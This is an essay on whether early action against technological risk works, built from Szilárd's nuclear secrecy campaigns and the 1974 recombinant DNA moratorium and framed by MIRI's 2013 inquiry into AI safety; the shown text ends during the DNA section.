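# What Makes Early Action on Technological Risk Succeed: Evidence from Nuclear Weapons, Biotechnology and Other Cases

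## What the question is and how success can be measured

Early action on technological risk means starting work to reduce a technology's dangers well before people expect them to cause harm. In 1939 and 1940, physicists held back papers on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn from them. In 1974, biologists stopped some of their experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). Governments have signed treaties to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The practical question is whether people can expect what they do now to help with a danger that is decades away.

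Early action on a technological risk may fail because the people who take it have to guess what the technology will look like, who will control it, and whether their rules will still be in force when the danger arrives. But waiting is risky too, because a technology is hard to change once whole industries depend on it. We can't settle which consideration weighs more by argument alone, but we can look at what happened when people did act early.

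### Where the inquiry came from

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, was working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and expected the important events to be at least a few decades off. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the best possible case against the institute's mission. Sinick (2013) set out the objection in *Can we know what to do about AI?*: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century, how could anyone know so far ahead what to do about it?

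Muehlhauser had turned this into a claim that history could test, that highly targeted action today can hardly ever improve how a specific event in the distant future turns out. Such action might have no lasting effect, fail to influence the event or make it worse. If the claim is true, the most anyone can do far in advance is to improve things broadly, for instance by building better decision-making institutions, and hope that these can handle the event when it comes.

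The two men listed people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. The cases ranged from Svante Arrhenius's 1896 work on carbon dioxide and climate to China's one-child policy. MIRI published the first findings after Sinick had looked at only a few of these cases, and warned that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It had already promised to publish the whole email exchange behind the findings, which made it harder to leave out inconvenient cases.

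Katja Grace, a research assistant at the institute, then studied two episodes in depth: the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, and the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA research. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) first asked how closely the episode resembled work on AI safety, and then how well it had gone. To answer the first question, she used a sceptic's description of what makes such work look unpromising.

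### Six features of an unpromising effort

Grace settled on six features after talking with the sceptic, Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The examples below come mostly from her study and from AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page that continued the search for cases.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The danger is unlike earlier problems | No weapon had ever worked by a nuclear chain reaction when Szilárd described one in 1934 |
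| Low scientific concern | Highly credentialed scientists are not very worried | Most other physicists took little interest in Szilárd's idea for about five years |
| Complex prediction | The forecast is harder to reason through than the basic physics of climate change | Judging whether an altered gut bacterium could cause an epidemic takes virology, bacteriology and epidemiology |
| Narrow solution | The measure has little value if the danger is not real | A pause in research only costs time if the experiments are safe, whereas better laboratory hygiene pays off anyway |
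| Little feedback | People get one attempt, with few signs of whether it is working | Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release |
| Early action | Work begins fifteen or more years before the predicted event | H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, thirty-one years before the first one |

The argument is that AI safety work has all six of these features and very few successful efforts do. AI Impacts pointed out that this leaves a gap, because successes of this kind could be rare either because such efforts usually fail or because hardly anyone makes them. A list of successes doesn't show whether one attempt in three succeeded, which would be encouraging, or one in a hundred, which would not.

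Recorded attempts seem to be scarce. AI Impacts described four that fit reasonably well. Three were by Szilárd, and the fourth was Wells's novel, which may not have been an attempt to change anything. That is too few cases, and too many from one man, to give a success rate. Asilomar fails the fifteen-year test because, as Grace found, the conference dealt almost entirely with experiments that scientists could already do. Most of the usable evidence must come from efforts with shorter warning times and only some of the six features, and readers need to keep in mind which features are missing.

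### Four senses of success

"Did it work?" can mean at least four things:

- The prediction was right. The danger was real and would have done harm if nobody had acted.
- The effort reached its intermediate goal, meaning the thing it directly tried to bring about, such as a pause, a treaty or a set of rules.
- The harm did not occur.
- The effort made the difference. Its counterfactual effect is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it.

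A warning can be correct, lead to the policy that campaigners wanted and be followed by no harm, even if the policy made no difference. Suppose that in 1990 a group of chemists warns that a cheap additive in plastic water pipes will begin to leach poison after twenty years. They campaign for a ban and get one in 2000. Later tests confirm that the additive would have leached as they feared, and nobody falls ill. But the pipe makers had all switched to another additive in 1998 because it was cheaper, and would never have gone back, so the ban had no counterfactual effect.

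Real efforts can also succeed by one measure and not by another. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's other study, Szilárd's main predictions were right and some of his secrecy held, but the secrecy may not have mattered much because the German bomb project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The biologists at Asilomar got their rules, but the hazards turned out to be close to non-existent.

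On the first sense, Grace cautions that a scientist who calls for precautions need not think the danger more likely than not, because a small chance of a very large catastrophe can justify considerable effort. If the danger proves unreal, the warning may still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. Whether a prediction was foolish is therefore a separate question from whether it failed, and it is much harder to answer decades later.

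Berger's later remarks on AI safety address only some of these senses of success. He now runs Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has funded AI safety for about ten years. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets there "have aged really well", which is mainly a claim about predictions. He also said that Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start, would clearly not exist without philanthropic money. That is a claim of counterfactual effect on an intermediate goal. We cannot tell from either remark whether the funding has made a catastrophe less likely, and Berger is judging his own organisation's bets.

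How much a real counterfactual effect matters depends on the kind of harm. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and strict procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the disease is a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem. If a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. Assuming every escape would otherwise cause an outbreak, the expected wait rises from one month to two. For harms that can happen only once, a precaution that merely lowers the rate delays the harm, which is worthwhile if people use the time for something better.

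The fourth sense matters most to a person deciding whether to act, and it is the hardest to establish. Sinick found this when he looked into a story about India. The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that India recovered quickly from its 1991 financial crisis because a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation ten years earlier had influenced most of the key officials. Pritchett put the benefit in the trillions of dollars, but said the think tank had seemed to achieve nothing in those ten years, so an evaluator in 1990 would have recorded a failure. Even today, an evaluator would have only Pritchett's account of its success, which Sinick could find no source or contact to check.

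### Why the record misleads

When people take precautions and no disaster follows, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the precautions worked or there was never much danger. The better the precautions, the more the original warning looks like a false alarm. Writers call this the preparedness paradox or, more loosely, the prevention paradox. The term "prevention paradox" originally referred to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point, restated in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026), that a preventive measure can do a population a great deal of good while offering little to each person who takes part. Both effects weaken support for prevention, Rose's because the benefit is thinly spread and the preparedness paradox because the benefit is invisible.

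As a disease disappears, people see less reason to vaccinate against it. In *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, a public health physician remarks that a case of polio would have made it much easier to persuade people. Elections may work in a similar way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation. It estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research from 2022, disputes the view that voters do not care about preparation and puts part of the blame on legislators who misjudge what the public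 wants. Both findings could be true, since people may favour preparation in general and still not reward politicians for damage that was prevented.

Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm requires evidence beyond the fact that no disaster happened. That evidence can come from a comparison, such as a place that took no precautions, or from later science that shows whether the feared mechanism was real. It can also come from relaxing the precautions and watching what happens, as biologists did with recombinant DNA over several years, without serious consequences. Without such evidence, the question has to stay open.

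A second distortion is a selection effect, because the cases we study are the ones people remember for their outcome. When Sinick posted his list, a commenter objected that many of the entries were famous because someone had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list meant almost nothing. Another compared such lists to choosing ten coin flips that came up heads and marvelling at the result. Grace concedes the same problem in the Asilomar case. The main actions met their immediate goals, but she had picked them "after the fact for being important".

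People also simplify the cases they remember. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, calls Szilárd half crank and half visionary, and says that his 1934 patent looks visionary only if the reader ignores its wrong and confused parts. Popular histories leave those parts out, partly because a story about one far-sighted person is more appealing than a story about a committee.

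There is also a bias against success, because quiet successes are forgotten too, for the reasons just given. Grace adds that a large, visible response to an imminent threat may depend on years of small, unseen work. A protest needs organisers, the organisers need evidence, and the evidence may exist because one person once persuaded some friends to look into the matter. A historian who sees only the protest will credit late action and overlook the early work behind it.

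So we can't tell how often early action works by counting remembered cases. The first commenter on Sinick's list allowed that systematic differences between its successes and failures could still be informative, which is a more modest use of the same cases. Even then, each case happened only once. Ord (2022), writing on the development of the atomic bomb, observes that the same process might not turn out the same way twice. He suggests reading such a history like another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can hint at dangers but can't replace a map.

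### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a dilemma facing anyone who wants to steer a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite this dilemma far more readily than they engage with the thinking behind it.

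Collingridge recommended a form of trial and error in which people keep designs flexible, spread decisions among many people, move in small steps and keep mistakes small enough to learn from. This is good advice wherever people can survive the mistakes. It helps much less against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens, the kind Berger's fifth feature describes.

When people cannot practise preventing a harm, they can sometimes track its likelihood by measuring a proxy. Grace gives the example of the collapse of the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If scientists are confident that the level of carbon dioxide in the air governs the chance of collapse, they can measure that level every year to learn whether policies are working, even if the current never weakens. Early action is more likely to succeed where people can find such a proxy and trust its link to the harm. Grace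 found no strong example of one in the recombinant DNA case.

### Three factors to test

If some early efforts work and others do not, three explanations come readily to mind.

Expert backing is support for action from recognised scientists in the field that produces the risk. If the risk comes from bacteria, for example, support from a microbiologist counts, but support from a famous physicist does not. Expert backing is the reverse of the second feature on Berger's list. Scientists in the field can often carry out a precaution themselves by not doing an experiment, and officials tend to believe them. Their careers also depend on the research going ahead.

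Public fear is worry about the risk among people outside the field, as shown in polls, protests or press coverage. Berger's list has no equivalent factor. Fear might push governments to act when experts alone could not, or it might push them towards the wrong target.

Lead time is the number of years between the first deliberate action and the harm, measured to either the date people expected it or the date it came. These dates can differ. Szilárd patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first bombs, but AI Impacts thinks it plausible that he expected them to take fifteen years or more. If the harm never comes, there is only an expected date, which people at the time may not have written down. A longer lead time is also not obviously better, because on Collingridge's account a technology is easier to steer early on, but people know less about its effects.

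The three factors are also linked. Public fear often begins with a warning from experts, and experts are quicker to worry about a danger that is close. With a few dozen cases at most, it will seldom be possible to compare cases that differ in only one factor. A fair comparison needs to assess each factor as it stood when people acted, because they may later remember being more concerned than they were. It also needs to record the outcome in all four senses.

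## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who fled from Germany to England in 1933, spent the next twelve years trying to influence how nuclear weapons would be developed. He kept his letters and telegrams, so historians can often follow day by day what he asked for and who agreed. Three times he made much the same proposal, that physicists should keep dangerous results among themselves. It failed in 1935, nearly succeeded in 1939 and succeeded in 1940, which allows a rough comparison within a single case.

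### The patent

In September 1933 Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes another nucleus and makes it release energy and two new neutrons. Each of those strikes a further nucleus, so one reaction leads to two, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about as many reactions as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

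Szilárd did not know which element, if any, would behave like this. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he suspected beryllium. The right element was uranium, whose nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, but nobody recognised this splitting, called fission, until December 1938. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists who ignored Szilárd were not fools, because his patent assumed a phenomenon that nobody had observed. Some of the reactions he described would have released no energy.

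Szilard applied for the patent in 1934 and asked for secrecy under a British law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown. He warned the government of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In September 1935 he explained his ideas in person at the army's research department in Woolwich. The War Office (1935) replied on 8 October that it saw no reason to keep the specification secret. But the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

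Writers disagree about what Szilárd wanted from the secret patent. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as the earliest case of nuclear arms control, an attempt to keep the idea from people who would misuse it. Szilárd's recollection, published in 1968 and quoted in BestRef's *The World Set Free (Spanish Wikipedia)*, supports this view. He said he had read H. G. Wells and "did not want this patent to become public". Wellerstein thinks Szilárd mainly wanted attention. Security and technical officials had to review a secret military patent and might then pay for research, and Szilárd did not expect it to stop any German. He may well have wanted both secrecy and attention. Grace leaves the question open and, according to MIRI's summary, concludes that the patent achieved neither aim.

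It may have been fortunate that nobody funded Szilárd's research. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad not to have searched for the chain reaction in Britain, because his work might have helped Germany build the bomb first.

In 1935 he also suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the form he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and they were not used to secrecy in science.

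### The campaign of 1939

News of fission reached New York, where Szilárd now lived, in January 1939, and he saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week of learning of fission. It was too late to keep the idea secret, but physicists could still withhold the measurements that would show whether it worked.

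Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy, was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilárd proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a telegram if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a telegram, the Paris team assumed that Szilárd had given up, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

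The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, again pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi still held that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would abide by the majority because this was a democracy. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers.

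Szilárd's friends then put together an alliance in about two weeks. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, telegraphed the plan to a friend in Joliot-Curie's team. Physicists would still submit papers, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret. A competing team in Washington also agreed, and Szilárd's group brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*.

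Joliot-Curie refused. His team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the release of neutrons. Szilárd explained that the report concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish anyway.

Weart found several other reasons in the team's papers and recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He feared that a team that withheld its results would lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, to one that published. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, or that everyone would keep to the pact. Szilárd had the backing of eminent physicists by then, but Joliot-Curie, whom he most needed to persuade,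 did not know it. As far as Joliot-Curie knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

The second French paper appeared on 22 April, with an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, which was starting a secret project by the end of April. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

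Grace finds that the publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes. Those programmes might still have begun if the Paris group had not published it, because the first French paper was already in print and a few other laboratories had the equipment to make the measurement. The pact might have delayed the programmes by some months, which could have been valuable on the eve of a war.

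### How withholding became routine

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most American scientists continued. Szilárd asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers that would have established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral who was sitting in on the committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

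Szilárd had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and Szilárd asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, took Szilárd's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

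In June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published a paper on the first step of the process that Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Meanwhile Gregory Breit, a physicist who knew Szilárd and had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, had persuaded the Academy's research council to form a committee on publications. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others to a few researchers, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium the following winter and sent its results to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in *Inference*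 of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

Breit's plan was close to the one Joliot-Curie had turned down. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but felt that the country was now practically at war. The French army had just collapsed. The request also came from the National Academy, so editors could see that it was not a private venture. The worsening war and the Academy's backing probably both helped, but we can't separate their effects because they came in the same month.

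Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution. The review system passed to a civilian government body and then to the army. Parts of it became permanent, which its creators had not intended.

### Did secrecy keep Germany from a reactor?

The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson had found that very pure graphite, a form of carbon, would work. German physicists got a wrong result from their own measurements and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Weart believes that the American measurement, if published, could have changed the course of the war. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, agrees that the German effort might have gone differently.

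The British experience offers some support for this. British physicists made the same mistake about graphite and later learned of it from the Americans, but nobody told the Germans, who never found the error.

But Ord points out that Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss. Even so, the German programme had other problems. For most of the war its physicists arranged their uranium in layers, which works less well than the lattice Szilárd thought of in 1939. A reactor would also have been only one step towards a bomb. Withholding Turner's paper achieved even less, because German physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, two months after he did.

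Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. This is a fair way to judge a precaution taken in 1940, when nobody in New York knew how the German work would turn out, even if the delay may have mattered little in the end.

### What the silence gave away

Secrecy can alert the people it is meant to keep uninformed. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how a Soviet expert noticed the shortage of American articles on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. The expert was the physicist Georgy Flerov, who wrote to Stalin. Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, which seems too early because American physicists stopped publishing only in the middle of that year.

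Flerov was right, but Soviet intelligence had better evidence by then. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, gave the Soviets a summary of the British research. Early in 1942 several spies reported that Britain, America and Germany were all working on a bomb. Flerov's letter can at most have added to this evidence. In 1943 the Soviet project still had only about twenty scientists.

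The Americans revealed information in a similar way in 1945, when they published an official account of the project and then cut a sentence from the second printing. The sentence was about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided the gap in the journals.

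### The letter to Roosevelt

While trying to keep results from Germany, Szilárd also sought money for American research. In July 1939 he and his friend Eugene Wigner drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island. Einstein agreed to write to President Roosevelt, warning of a German bomb and asking him to support uranium research. Alexander Sachs, an adviser to the president, delivered the letter on 11 October. Ten days later the new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting.

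Grace finds that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work on the bomb. In the popular version, which Physics World repeats, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The spending figures fit Grace's view. By Ord's count, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years up to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

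The push for an American bomb programme came from Britain. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons. By July 1941 a British committee called MAUD had concluded that a bomb was practical, and it sent its report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He helped convince Ernest Lawrence and Vannevar Bush that a bomb was practical. Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then removed the work from Briggs's control.

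Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later if Einstein had never written. He thinks some other part of the government, perhaps the navy, would have formed a committee like the one Einstein's letter prompted. The navy already knew about the subject. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, that Pegram telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives, who asked to be kept informed. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

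According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, secrecy also probably delayed the American bomb by a significant time, because Briggs kept silent about the MAUD report and Breit was secretive about a key part of bomb physics.

### Fear of a German bomb

Szilárd and his friends wanted an American programme because they feared a German one. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that this fear brought nuclear weapons into the world early, perhaps by a decade. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full programme, partly because it expected a bomb to come too late for the war, so the Manhattan Project had no German bomb to deter. Belfield argues that the American government would have found the cost hard to justify without the war. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

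A commenter on Belfield's essay called this hindsight. In 1939 nobody in America could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the consequences of being wrong were enormous. Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, which was that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and that Germany still had excellent physicists. The German War Office had in fact started a project that April. *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, explains that after Hiroshima American publicists exaggerated the race, but that the scientists who lobbied for the bomb had sincerely believed in it. The German government may have had a similar fear. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg later attributed its interest in nuclear physics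 to concern about an American bomb.

The charge is harder to answer for the later years of the war. Fear of Germany was a main reason for the British and American programmes, yet Ord finds that neither country made much effort to spy on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. That autumn Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter and resigned, the only scientist to do so. Another of Belfield's commenters points out that the rest of the Los Alamos laboratory had the same information. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a 2024 history of the German programme recounts that the captured German physicists were incredulous when they heard about Hiroshima.

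Szilárd's responsibility for this depends on how much the Einstein letter affected the timing of the bomb. If it had little effect, he deserves little of the blame or credit for an early bomb. The fear was still a cause, because it also drove the British work, which did make a difference. Whether a later bomb would have been safer is uncertain. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that, without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and probably in several countries at about the same time.

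### The scientists and the use of the bomb

Szilárd's views on using the bomb changed. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the work, arguing that people would not make the sacrifices peace required unless they had seen the weapon used in this war. By March 1945 he was writing a memorandum on the need for international control. Einstein again gave him an introduction to Roosevelt, but the president died on 12 April. An aide to the new president, Harry Truman, sent Szilárd to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilárd's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

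On 11 June Szilárd and six colleagues signed the Franck Report. They argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place would start an arms race, which only international control could then stop. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. On 17 July Szilárd and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition probably never reached him. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had many of the signatories dismissed. Truman may have been the wrong person to petition anyway. He never ordered the bombs' use, according to the title of an article in Wellerstein's (2026) list of publications.

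Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied these failures in a report that Langosco (2022) summarises in *Linkpost*. They also describe how Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance. Burja and Lerangis conclude that only the people who make a decision can count on shaping it, because prestige, access and good arguments are not enough. Szilárd once had a similar idea. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan for a "Bund", a society that would select gifted teenagers and train them to lead.

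Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. A commenter objected that Szilárd and Bohr had far more influence than most scientists and failed because the task was so hard. Officials saw them as experts on building the bomb and had no reason to defer to them on its use. Chance also played a part, since Roosevelt might have read Szilárd's memorandum if he had lived a little longer. Bush's experience suggests that a position inside the government was not enough either. He had the power to launch the bomb programme, and he too pressed for international control, but that effort failed with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

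### Leaks and the American lead

The Manhattan Project had much stronger means of keeping secrets than Szilárd had, but Ord's study of its leaks finds that key ideas still got out between two months and two years after the breakthrough. Soviet spies obtained the summary of the MAUD research at about the same time as American scientists. They later collected perhaps 10,000 pages, which historians often estimate saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord concludes that a leading team would have almost no spare time at the end to work on safety, and that developers of artificial intelligence should therefore do this work alongside the rest of their research.

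Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and that it could draw on many communist sympathisers abroad. His dates also show that a lead in weapons can outlast a lead in ideas. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and Britain followed in 1952, although its scientists had worked inside the American project. Spies could copy a design, but their governments still had to find the uranium and build the factories. The lead would be shorter for a technology that needs little beyond the idea.

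### Backing, fear and lead time

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes Grace as finding limited or ambiguous success at best. But the actions differed considerably in who supported them and how long before Hiroshima they came.

| Action | Lead time to Hiroshima | Expert backing | Immediate aim | Likely effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, 1934 | 11 years | Almost none | Kept secret from 1936, but no military interest | None |
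| Joint delay of publication, 1939 | 6 years | Wide, without Joliot-Curie | Failed | Prepared physicists for later secrecy |
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | 6 years | A few eminent physicists | Reached: a committee | Little |
| Withholding of papers, 1940 | 5 years | Nearly all American fission researchers | Reached | Probably slowed German work, perhaps without consequence |
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | 8 weeks | About 70 scientists, but not the official panel | Failed | None visible |

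Expert backing made the most difference where the experts could act by themselves. Physicists wrote the papers and edited the journals, so once they agreed on secrecy, they could impose it within weeks and without the government's help. Their control also meant that one refusal was enough to break the pact of 1939. In 1945, politicians and soldiers made the decision about the use of the bomb, and a petition with seventy signatures had little effect.

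Public fear played little part in these events. Weart told the Nuclear Museum that the idea of atomic bombs was in circulation by about 1915. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* describes how Winston Churchill told four million newspaper readers in the late 1930s that nuclear energy might soon be harnessed. But nobody campaigned about atomic bombs, and after 1940 secrecy kept the public from knowing there was anything to campaign about. Press coverage harmed the secrecy effort once, when the report from Washington gave the French a reason to publish.

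The most successful effort came late, five years before the bomb and with a war already under way. In 1935 Szilárd could not say which element would sustain a chain reaction, so his colleagues had good reason to ignore him. But Wellerstein acknowledges that his early start left him better prepared than anyone else when the news of fission came. Szilárd also had a plan for secrecy that Breit could later adapt.

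## Biologists and recombinant DNA, 1971 to the present

In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their own experiments, about a year after learning how easy those experiments had become. They did this in peacetime, whereas American physicists had agreed to withhold their fission papers only after a war had begun. The rules the biologists drew up in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast shaped laboratory work for decades, and people who worry about a new technology still call for another Asilomar. But the danger the biologists had thought immediate turned out to hardly exist.

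### A cancer virus in a gut bacterium

*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how biologists make recombinant DNA. They start with plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. An enzyme cuts the loops open, and a similar treatment cuts DNA from another species into pieces. When the two are mixed, some loops close up with a foreign piece inside. The biologists put these loops into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit the foreign piece, which usually makes up less than a thousandth of the cell's DNA.

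In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in animals, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan in a course taught by the biologist Robert Pollack, who phoned Berg to say he thought it was dangerous. If the bacteria escaped and spread, they might carry cancer genes into people's intestines. Grace reports that Berg was annoyed and found the objection hard to believe, but he discussed it with colleagues and dropped the experiment.

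Few laboratories then had the skill to do such work. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Berg later said that the technique could be a high school experiment. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences by letter and, by a smaller majority, to make the letter public. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in the letter of "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a study committee.

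### The moratorium

The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974 its eleven members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself, as Berg had planned to do. They asked only for care with a third type, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to Grace, they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

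David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and committee member, was not sure anyone would listen. As far as Grace could find, everyone did, including scientists who thought the pause unnecessary.

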